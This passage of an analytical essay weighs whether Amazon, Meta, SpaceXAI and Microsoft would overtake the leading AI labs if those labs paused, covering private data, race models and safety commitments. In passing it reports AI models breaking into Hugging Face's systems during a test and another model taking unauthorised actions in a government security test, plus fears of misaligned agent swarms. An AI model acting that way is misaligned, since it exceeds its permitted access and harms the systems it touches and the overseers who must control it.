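which is close to the 72.6 percent that Fable 5.2 manages on its first attempt. In practice the gain would be much smaller, because a model that fails at a hard task once usually fails at it again for the same reason. Something also has to pick out the successful attempt, which is easy for code with good tests and hard for a research plan.

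Amazon also plans to use the chips that make Ergo fast to speed up other companies' models. If those included Anthropic's, Amazon would be giving the same advantage to a much stronger competitor.

Amazon would profit from that too, because Bedrock earns money whichever model customers choose and Amazon's stake in Anthropic becomes more valuable when Claude does well. Ergo protects Amazon if its suppliers raise prices or leave, and it can do that even six months behind the leading models.

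### What Amazon would have to change to lead

A model built to be the best would probably differ from Ergo. It might use more parameters per token and reason for longer, which would make it slower and more expensive to run. DeSantis told customers that Ergo's price would stay the same until Amazon found a way to cut it further. Amazon could keep that promise and build a second, more expensive line of models, but the two lines would compete for the same researchers.

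Amazon would also need to move chips from paying customers to its researchers, especially for reinforcement learning on the long tasks where Ergo is weakest.

The team also needs to stay together. In the year before Ergo came out, Amazon replaced the head of its AI work, closed a lab and stopped developing most of its models. Some of that was probably necessary, but researchers who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may well consider offers from Meta. A second strong base model from Abbeel's team would be much better evidence of research depth than Ergo is.

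Meta's rebuild is a rough comparison. Its first new model, Muse Spark, took about nine months and was some four months behind the leaders. Amazon took about 11 months and is around six months behind. Half a year after Muse Spark, Muse Wonder brought Meta to within weeks of the leaders' public models. If Amazon improved as fast, it would be close to the leaders by June 2027, when DeSantis hoped it would be mentioned alongside them. But Meta had hired people who had worked on o1, and it assigned thousands of engineers to build training tasks.

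If Amazon began a year-long pause six months behind the leaders and copied their work at the speed they used to advance, it would catch up after six months. If it then made its own discoveries at a quarter of that speed, it would end the year six weeks ahead. That lead would be only about three weeks if the leaders' unreleased models were three months ahead of their released ones. If the leaders only slowed to half speed, Amazon would need a year to catch up, or 18 months counting the unreleased models.

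Amazon would also have to decide whether to keep publishing its models' weights. If an open successor to Ergo surpassed the paused labs' models, Amazon would have advanced the frontier but would lose the lead almost immediately, because Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers could download the model the same day and start improving it. A slowdown would also be harder to restore than after a closed release, because nobody could take the weights back.

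## Private data and access to users

According to Stan, Amazon's plan for catching up relies partly on proprietary data, as well as its chips and cloud business. Meta, SpaceXAI and Microsoft also have data that competitors can't download, such as rocket designs and records of how programmers work. All four companies can also put a new model in front of millions of people, but that access, unlike the data, can't make the model better.

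### How data and distribution help

In pre-training, private text only adds to the volume of data, and even a large archive may add little. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google offered $10 million for the records of Spirit, a collapsed airline, including 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. If an email averages 200 tokens and a message 30, these total about 35 billion tokens, or roughly a thousandth of a 30-trillion-token training run. Google presumably wanted the records because they show how a company's staff do their work, which web pages rarely show.

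Records of real work can also supply tasks for reinforcement learning. Suppose a programmer fixes a bug in a project on GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, and adds a test that the old code fails. An AI company can give its model the old code, hide the fix, and reward attempts that pass the programmer's test.

People's corrections are useful too. In 2025 Cursor trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28 percent. This is good evidence that usage data can improve a product, but predicting a programmer's next edit is a narrow skill.

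*Distribution* means ready access to users. Microsoft can add an assistant to Word, and Meta can put one in WhatsApp. This access brings in revenue to pay for chips and produces usage records that may help with training. But reaching a billion people doesn't in itself make a model more capable. Microsoft, for example, had Windows and Office while its best AI products ran on OpenAI's models.

There is a popular argument that usage data compounds a lead, because a better model attracts more users, whose data makes the model better still. Suppose that doubling the data adds one point to a model's score, and that each extra point attracts 10 percent more users. A company that doubles its users gains a point, then 0.14 points from the extra users this attracts, then 0.02, and so on. The total is

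1 / (1 − 0.14) ≈ 1.16 points

so the loop adds very little. With these invented numbers, each point would have to double the number of users for the gains to keep growing. That could happen for a while in coding, where customers switch quickly to the best model, but it can't continue once most programmers have switched.

### What the firms have used, and what they may not use

Much of the public information comes from the training data summaries that EU law requires developers to publish. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades these summaries, gives none of the four firms or the leading labs more than a C+ for transparency.

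The table compares Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), and Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) and *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Trained on chats with the model itself | Data from the firm's other products | Source of AI-written data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Yes | Facebook and Instagram | Unnamed AI models |
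| Grok 4.5 | Yes | Yes, but the filing describes only Grok conversations | xAI's own models |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | No | Consumer Copilot conversations | Microsoft's own models |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | No | GitHub Copilot prompts from individual plans | Microsoft's own models |

More than three billion people use a Meta app every day. Meta trains on their public posts and their conversations with its AI, but it has said it doesn't train on private messages between friends unless someone in the chat shares them with the AI. Its Muse agent could become a richer source of training data. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (Booth, 2026) reports that the agent maps users and their contacts, including people who don't use Muse, and shares anonymised insights across Meta's system. Meta could share these insights without training on them.

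European regulators delayed Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' posts by about a year. Meta paused the plan in June 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's urgent request to block it, finding provisionally that Meta had a legitimate interest in using adults' public posts. Meta started training on them that month.

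SpaceXAI's position in Europe is less secure. In August 2024 the Irish commission used emergency powers to take X to the High Court over its use of posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected from Europeans between May and the start of August. The commission opened a wider inquiry in April 2025, which Constantin describes as still under way in September 2026. The inquiry could lead to a fine or an order to change how the company trains its models, but it covers only European users' posts. xAI says it doesn't train on posts by X users who have opted out.

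SpaceXAI also has data from Cursor, whose *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes trillions of tokens that record how programmers and their AI agents work with code. xAI's filing doesn't name Cursor, which shows how little these documents can reveal. Cursor's customers can use a privacy mode to keep their code out of training, but The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers noticed a potential problem in the weeks before the company launched an agent called Grok Bot in August.

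Cursor also uses other companies' models. In August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying the tool, which SpaceX has since renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed on December 2 to keep supplying its models, with stronger protections on how their outputs can be used. SpaceX can therefore still use OpenAI's models to attract programmers, and it probably keeps the records of what they ask for, but it may not be free to train on the answers.

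Training Grok on SpaceX's engineering records is only a plan so far. In August Musk said that Grok 5 would train on everything the company had produced in 25 years, to make the world's best AI engineer, according to 新智元. He also told staff that Grok would learn from their work. SpaceX hasn't specified which internal records it will use or how it will protect privacy, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*. US export rules also restrict who may see technical data about rockets, so SpaceX would have to prevent a public model from reproducing much of this material.

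Microsoft's filings are the most specific about how it used customers' data. It took prompts from Copilot users who hadn't opted out, had its own model write new answers, and scored them with a *reward model*, which is trained to judge responses. It didn't train its models to imitate the logged answers, many of which came from OpenAI's models. Microsoft also removed the records of agents using tools, though these might have helped most with long tasks.

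The GitHub data came only from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, so it excludes companies on business plans. Microsoft promises in *Data for AI model development* not to use enterprise customers' data without permission. This protects most of the private code, email and spreadsheets on Microsoft's servers, which are probably its most valuable data. Microsoft can also collect public code from GitHub, but so can its competitors.

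Amazon has disclosed the least. AWS, its cloud business, says that it may train on "licensed and proprietary datasets", a phrase that could cover almost any data. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives the Nova models zero for disclosing their main sources of licensed data, although Amazon had announced a deal with the New York Times. Amazon promises cloud customers that it won't train its base models on what they send to Bedrock. In 2023 it paid $25 million to settle a US case over children's Alexa recordings, and the settlement also barred it from improving its products with recordings that people had asked it to delete.

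The companies could change these promises. GitHub expanded its use of Copilot data after notifying users and letting them opt out. But the US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that companies that quietly rewrite their privacy terms to allow AI training may be breaking the law. Microsoft and Amazon would also risk losing cloud customers whose business is worth far more to them than the data.

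### Whether private data has raised general capability

The best evidence that private data has helped a company catch up is SpaceXAI's recovery, which began when it trained Grok 4.5 with Cursor. Axios reported that the company published a chart at launch in which the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests.

But Grok 4.5 also had a new base model and a lot of reinforcement learning. Cursor also added science and mathematics tasks and research papers to make the model good at more than coding. To isolate the effect of its usage data, Cursor would have to train the same model twice, once with the data and once with an equal amount of other code, then compare the results on outside tests. It hasn't published such a comparison.

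Private data can also make a model look better than it is. Cursor left its own test, CursorBench, out of the Grok 4.5 results because an old copy of its code had accidentally gone into the training data.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives a more useful comparison, since Cursor says it removed that data for later models. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3 percent on CursorBench 4.0, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7 but behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.8. If Cursor's data were enough to put a company ahead of the leaders, Grok should have come first on Cursor's own coding test. Grok did beat Fable in electrical engineering, by 64.0 to 56.4 percent, and on legal work, by 19.6 to 6.7. Programmers' coding sessions are unlikely to explain a lead in law, so other training tasks probably contributed more.

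Amazon's internal tasks provide even less support. Amazon drew them from businesses as varied as retail and chip design but kept their data out of training, so they can't have improved Ergo. If other internal data had given Ergo a special understanding of Amazon's work, it would probably have done well on these tasks, but it trailed GPT-6 Astra badly.

Companies may still make good use of private data by keeping it for testing. Poor tests seem to have contributed to the problems with Meta's Behemoth, and better tests would have helped more than another trillion tokens of Facebook posts.

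Meta's own explanation of its data also weakens the strongest claims for the value of posts from its apps. Meta credits public and licensed data with the "breadth and quality needed for general intelligence", and credits the posts with making models aware of context and helping them behave as people expect. The company already had billions of users when it released Llama 4, and the model still disappointed.

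### What the leading labs have instead

OpenAI and Anthropic also have plenty of usage data. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and Anthropic has had a similar policy since autumn 2025, which also covers coding sessions on its consumer plans. Both exclude business customers' data by default. Google has YouTube, Search and its own AI products, so it can match Meta's reach and much of the variety of Meta's data. A second-tier developer's private data would have to be better than all of this to give it an advantage, and it would be hard to argue that X posts are better.

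Ordinary usage data also becomes less useful as models improve. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from differences between good and bad attempts. If it succeeds with probability p, the variance in a pass-or-fail score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a task it solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 99 percent of the time. Most people ask for things that a frontier model can already do, so training on a billion more such requests would improve it very little.

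Companies therefore build harder tasks. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified a problem and how to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents built and tested the environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Microsoft chose AI-generated coding tasks over human-written ones because it needed a large number of tasks that a computer could check. According to Fortune, some Meta staff considered the data-collection tasks given to the company's engineers mind-numbing.

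The leading labs can do all of this too, and they have stronger models to build the tasks. They would also keep serving customers during a pause in training, so they could still collect usage data and train on it when the pause ended.

### Which data would matter most in a slowdown

If the leaders slowed, a follower would need examples of work that current models can't do, preferably with a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Detailed records of long software projects would be the most useful, because tests can check the code and better coding models speed up AI research. SpaceXAI probably has the strongest collection, through Cursor. Microsoft might have a better one if its business customers gave permission, but most have little reason to let a supplier train on their private code.

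Companies can also record their own engineers, which doesn't require customers' consent. A record of a failed experiment at Meta, including why the researcher tried it and what fixed it, could teach a model more about building AI than millions of Instagram captions. But Meta began collecting employee data in April 2026 and stopped in June, after private conversations and performance data became visible across the company. SpaceX's rocket records are useful because physical tests show which designs worked, but the records would help more with engineering than with training the next Grok.

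In the earlier example, a follower starts three months behind and ends a year-long pause a little over two months ahead. If private data let it make discoveries a third faster, which is a generous assumption, it would end three months ahead, a gain of only about three weeks.

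## Whether the four firms would go on while the leaders slowed

Private data, chips and good researchers help a company take the lead only if it keeps training better models. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind slowed, the managers of the other four firms would have to decide whether to slow down too.

The four firms could take the lead without deciding to race. During a long pause, any of them that kept to its ordinary plans and could still make discoveries would eventually pass the leaders, even if its chief executive was happy to be third.

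### Why a follower would want to go on

When a leader stops, the lead becomes easier to take. A follower that was spending billions on a chance of fourth place could get first place for the same money. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026 when it called for the option of a coordinated pause, warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). It also conceded that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to another, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

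Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a contest in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, and taking more care slows it down. The winner's level of care determines the chance that everyone avoids a disaster.

Suppose the leader takes enough care to avoid disaster with probability p. Its lead is d, the amount of care a follower would have to give up to overtake it. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. A disaster is worth nothing to anybody. The follower can expect about p − d if it overtakes and (1 − e)p if it stays behind, so racing pays when

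e × p > d

With p = 0.9, d = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the follower expects 0.8 from racing and 0.45 from holding back. It would hold back only if e were below about 0.11, that is, if it hardly cared who won. The leader can work this out too, so in equilibrium it takes no more care than d/e, which here means a 20 percent chance of avoiding disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each team in the model takes care equal to μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is 1 and e is 0.5, three teams would have a 67 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and seven teams would have a 29 percent chance. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a follower that knows it is close also knows that a small cut in safety could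 let it win.

Real AI companies can make plenty of money even in fourth place, because they aren't in a single race with one winner. Amodei told a conference in September that companies get perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the value they could from today's AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). If he's right, a follower could grow for years without a better model. It would then lose less money by stopping, though it would still earn more by being first.

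### Why a follower might stop anyway

A disaster would also hurt a firm that kept going. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A chief executive who believed this would think hard before continuing, but one who found it exaggerated, or who trusted the company's own safeguards, wouldn't have much reason to stop.

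Companies also fear lawsuits. Mark Zuckerberg argues that AI companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful regardless of what its competitors do. It is a weaker deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

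Staff might also object. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,386 signatories at AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Three signatories hold senior jobs at Meta: Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist for AI; Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research; and Summer Yue, who directs its work on alignment and risk. Zhao commented that the labs were very close to AI that could beat the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that society might not be ready. Zhao was one of the main contributors to OpenAI's o1, so Meta would suffer a serious loss if Zhao left.

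But nobody who signed threatened to resign. In the statement, the signers describe "intense competitive pressure" on companies not to slow alone and ask governments to help, so a researcher could sign it and still start a training run. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

A law could stop a follower whatever its managers wanted. There isn't one yet.

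### How much the leading labs have held back

The leading labs' first known pauses in 2026 followed accidents. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an internal test. After incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test, Anthropic stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning tasks on unreleased models for several weeks. By September 1 it had resumed most reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

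Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that these were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of September 12. An hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed early that afternoon. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work (Berkowitz gives the times).

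None of them had agreed to a particular speed. Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. OpenAI said that week that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety measures for several weeks, according to 凤凰网's *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026). It didn't name any of the four followers as partners.

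On November 30 Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if the work isn't going well enough by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

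The new essay also outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors with little human help), and pacing. One speed limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

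It's hard to judge how far the six-week delay set Anthropic back. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter there, Archimedes, asks whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another, RogerDearnaley, points out that Anthropic is making other sacrifices besides the delay, including moving many researchers to safety work. Both may be right. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning, so investors evidently weren't alarmed.

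### What the four firms have said and done

The table compares each firm's response to the September proposal with the two voluntary agreements from the autumn. The last column summarises the safety frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025 and xAI published that August. The companies may have changed them since.

| Firm | Response to the call for a slower pace | White House accord, September 29 | Paris Call, November 9 | What would make the firm halt |
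|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown | Signed | Not signed | It stops developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, if it can't reduce the risk |
| SpaceXAI | Musk endorsed it | Signed | Not signed | It may temporarily shut down a system whose continued use would make a catastrophe more likely |
| Microsoft | No known position | Not signed | Signed | It pauses development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce |
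| Amazon | No known position | Not signed | Not signed | It won't deploy a model with certain dangerous capabilities until it has suitable safeguards |

Neither agreement limits how fast anyone improves AI. The White House accord asks companies for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. It creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

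The Paris Call, a declaration from a meeting that President Macron of France hosted, comes closer. Its signatories promise to have a way to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) shows. But they don't say when they would use it. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth, and it contains no shared risk limits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. (The Dutch government lists nine companies and Stanciuc counts ten, but Microsoft is the only one of the four followers on either list.)

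Meta's Zuckerberg gave the clearest refusal. In a post on September 15, he wrote that each lab can slow down by itself when safety requires it, and has good reason to because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without first calling on everyone else to do the same. He did agree with Amodei about outside evaluators, 凤凰网 reports. Later that month he repeated that companies could pause over safety concerns (The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026)).

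His argument works for faults that customers notice, but much less well for models still inside a lab. The summer's accidents happened during tests, before any customer could have taken their business elsewhere. Delaying a product also doesn't stop a company from training the next model.

Zuckerberg also wrote that using most of a company's compute to serve people is safer than racing toward recursive self-improvement. Meta could use most of its compute that way and still take the lead. A fifth of the computing power at its big sites would be enough for five to ten simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 operations each.

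The White House accord suited Zuckerberg's position well, and he was its main architect. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he raised the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, then circulated a draft before the executives met Trump.

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, has taken the dangers of a race seriously, at least between countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt before joining Meta, argued that a country that tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. But Scale AI, his company at the time, had also bought a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. Neither the paper nor the advertisement suggests that he would hold Meta back because Anthropic had stopped.

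Meta would very probably go on, unless its own model frightened it or a law intervened.

**SpaceXAI.** Musk's statements suggest that SpaceXAI would slow too, but his record is a reason to discount them. In 2023 he backed an open letter calling for a six-month halt (Dawn, 2026) to the development of AI models more powerful than GPT-4. He founded xAI the same month, and it released its first Grok model that November. A halt would have given xAI time to catch up with OpenAI.

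Musk was in a similar position in September 2026. He had little to lose by endorsing a slower pace, since Grok was behind and his competitors would have had to slow down the most. Three days later, Fortune reported in a headline that he was living in an Airstream trailer to oversee xAI's "biggest expansion yet". Since then, the company has finished pre-training Grok 4.8, and Musk has predicted that Grok 5 will beat Claude Opus 5.5. He may well be sincere about the danger, which he has talked about for more than a decade, but he kept building AI both times he called for restraint.

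Musk signed the White House accord, and he might accept a slowdown that bound everyone. Anthropic also pays SpaceX a lot of rent, which gives him some reason to stay on good terms with it. But without a binding agreement, I expect SpaceXAI would go on.

**Microsoft.** On paper, Microsoft has made the strongest promise to stop, because its framework covers development as well as release. Mustafa Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that the company wouldn't continue to develop a system that might run away from it. In September 2026, Microsoft drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct that puts human control above capability and requires models to accept shutdown, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft covers how models should behave but sets no conditions for when the company should stop training them, and Microsoft doesn't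 plan to use a revised version until 2027.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch in September but didn't sign the accord. Its president, Brad Smith, joined the Paris meeting by video, and the company launched seven models eight days after signing the Paris declaration. The launch didn't violate the declaration, which doesn't ask anyone to release fewer models, but it suggests that Microsoft sees safety commitments as compatible with a full release schedule.

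Nadella has sounded comfortable with others leading, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as well as its own. It would lose less by stopping than Meta would. But Microsoft also wants to be self-sufficient in AI, and if OpenAI stopped supplying new models, that goal would become more urgent. Microsoft would probably go on unless its own tests showed something alarming.

**Amazon** has said the least of the four firms about whether it would slow down. Jeff Bezos, its founder, was at the White House lunch, but the company signed neither agreement. Andy Jassy has sounded comfortable with others leading, and Peter DeSantis has talked about Amazon's models joining the leading ones, but not about when to stop. Amazon released Ergo on December 1, the day after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. It had clearly planned the launch long before, so the timing isn't evidence of how it reacted.

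Amazon's framework would let it train a dangerous model and keep it in-house. The company has little need to be first, but nothing it has published would require it to stop if others did, so it would probably continue at its own speed.

The other frameworks don't require a firm to halt when a competitor pauses either. Every halt in the table depends on what the firm finds in its own models or on its own judgment of the risk. Competition can also weaken these promises. Dawn reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold back potentially dangerous AI for cases where rivals were close to matching it. If a company as worried about safety as Anthropic makes its restraint depend on its rivals, a follower with a real chance of taking the lead could easily do the same.

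### Whether autumn 2026 tested the question

Events since the summer look at first like a trial run of the leaders slowing down. Two of the three leading labs paused some of their training, the heads of all three endorsed a slower pace, and Meta nearly closed its gap to the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

The leaders' public releases hardly slowed. In the ten weeks after September 12 they released at least seven models: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon, and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic also had a stronger model that it hadn't released. The leaders had trained many of these models before the endorsements, so any real slowdown would show up in their 2027 releases.

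The timing doesn't fit Meta's gains either. Meta launched Muse Wonder a month after Amodei's essay, and must have started pre-training it well before that. Meta's new team, new base model and engineers building training tasks explain its progress much better than a short pause at OpenAI does.

The pauses were too short for anyone to measure their effect. The frontier has advanced about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a leading lab that stopped completely would have lost about half a point in two weeks and about 1.6 points in six. The actual pauses covered only part of each lab's work, so the labs lost even less. By comparison, Epoch's confidence interval for a single model, Muse Spark, was more than 11 points wide.

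The autumn was a better test of whether the four firms were willing to keep going. Amodei publicly asked the industry to slow, with the support of the other leading labs. Meta refused, Musk agreed but kept expanding, and Microsoft and Amazon continued their launches. As far as is publicly known, none of the four held back a training run. This is fairly good evidence that they would keep going if the leaders slowed slightly as a precaution, though they could reasonably have concluded that there was no slowdown to join.

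It is weaker evidence about whether the four firms would join a full stop after a disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer after their own models had misbehaved. Amodei wanted every company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, but Meta rejected a joint slowdown a month after disclosing a less severe incident of its own in August. If an AI system caused deaths or shut down a country's banks, the followers would face angry politicians, frightened staff and nervous customers too. I think such a stop would spread to them much more easily than Anthropic's six-week delay has.

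### The objection that a freeze would protect the leaders

Critics of pacing see it as a way for the leading labs to keep their lead. If everyone froze today, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be selling the best models, and nobody would be allowed to catch up. Embedded evaluators and audits would also burden a small company more than a rich one. Critics can cite Amodei's own essay, in which he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

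On the night of the endorsements, David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Anthropic's delay partly answers him, because the company slowed some of its work alone, before any law required it. But six weeks is a small sacrifice, and the company hasn't agreed to keep slowing while others catch up. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

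The leaders usually reply that a law should bind everyone. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). If the law capped capability, the followers could catch up and the leaders would lose their advantage, whereas critics fear that a law would protect it.

The details of a law could still favor one side. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for a government power to block the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. With that power alone, officials couldn't stop a follower from training such a model and using it internally. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait would most slow the companies whose best models do much of the research, so it would probably hold back Anthropic more than Amazon. A ceiling could also make companies just below it rush to pass it before the law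 took effect.

A law that covers every AI company isn't close. Trump told reporters in September that AI companies should police themselves, and Zuckerberg has argued that each lab can manage its own pace. Until that changes, any slowdown will be voluntary, so the leading labs could speed up again if Meta or SpaceXAI drew level. Anthropic's change of policy in February suggests that they would. A follower's best chance would come from a mandatory slowdown that applied only to the leaders, such as a government order against particular companies after an accident.
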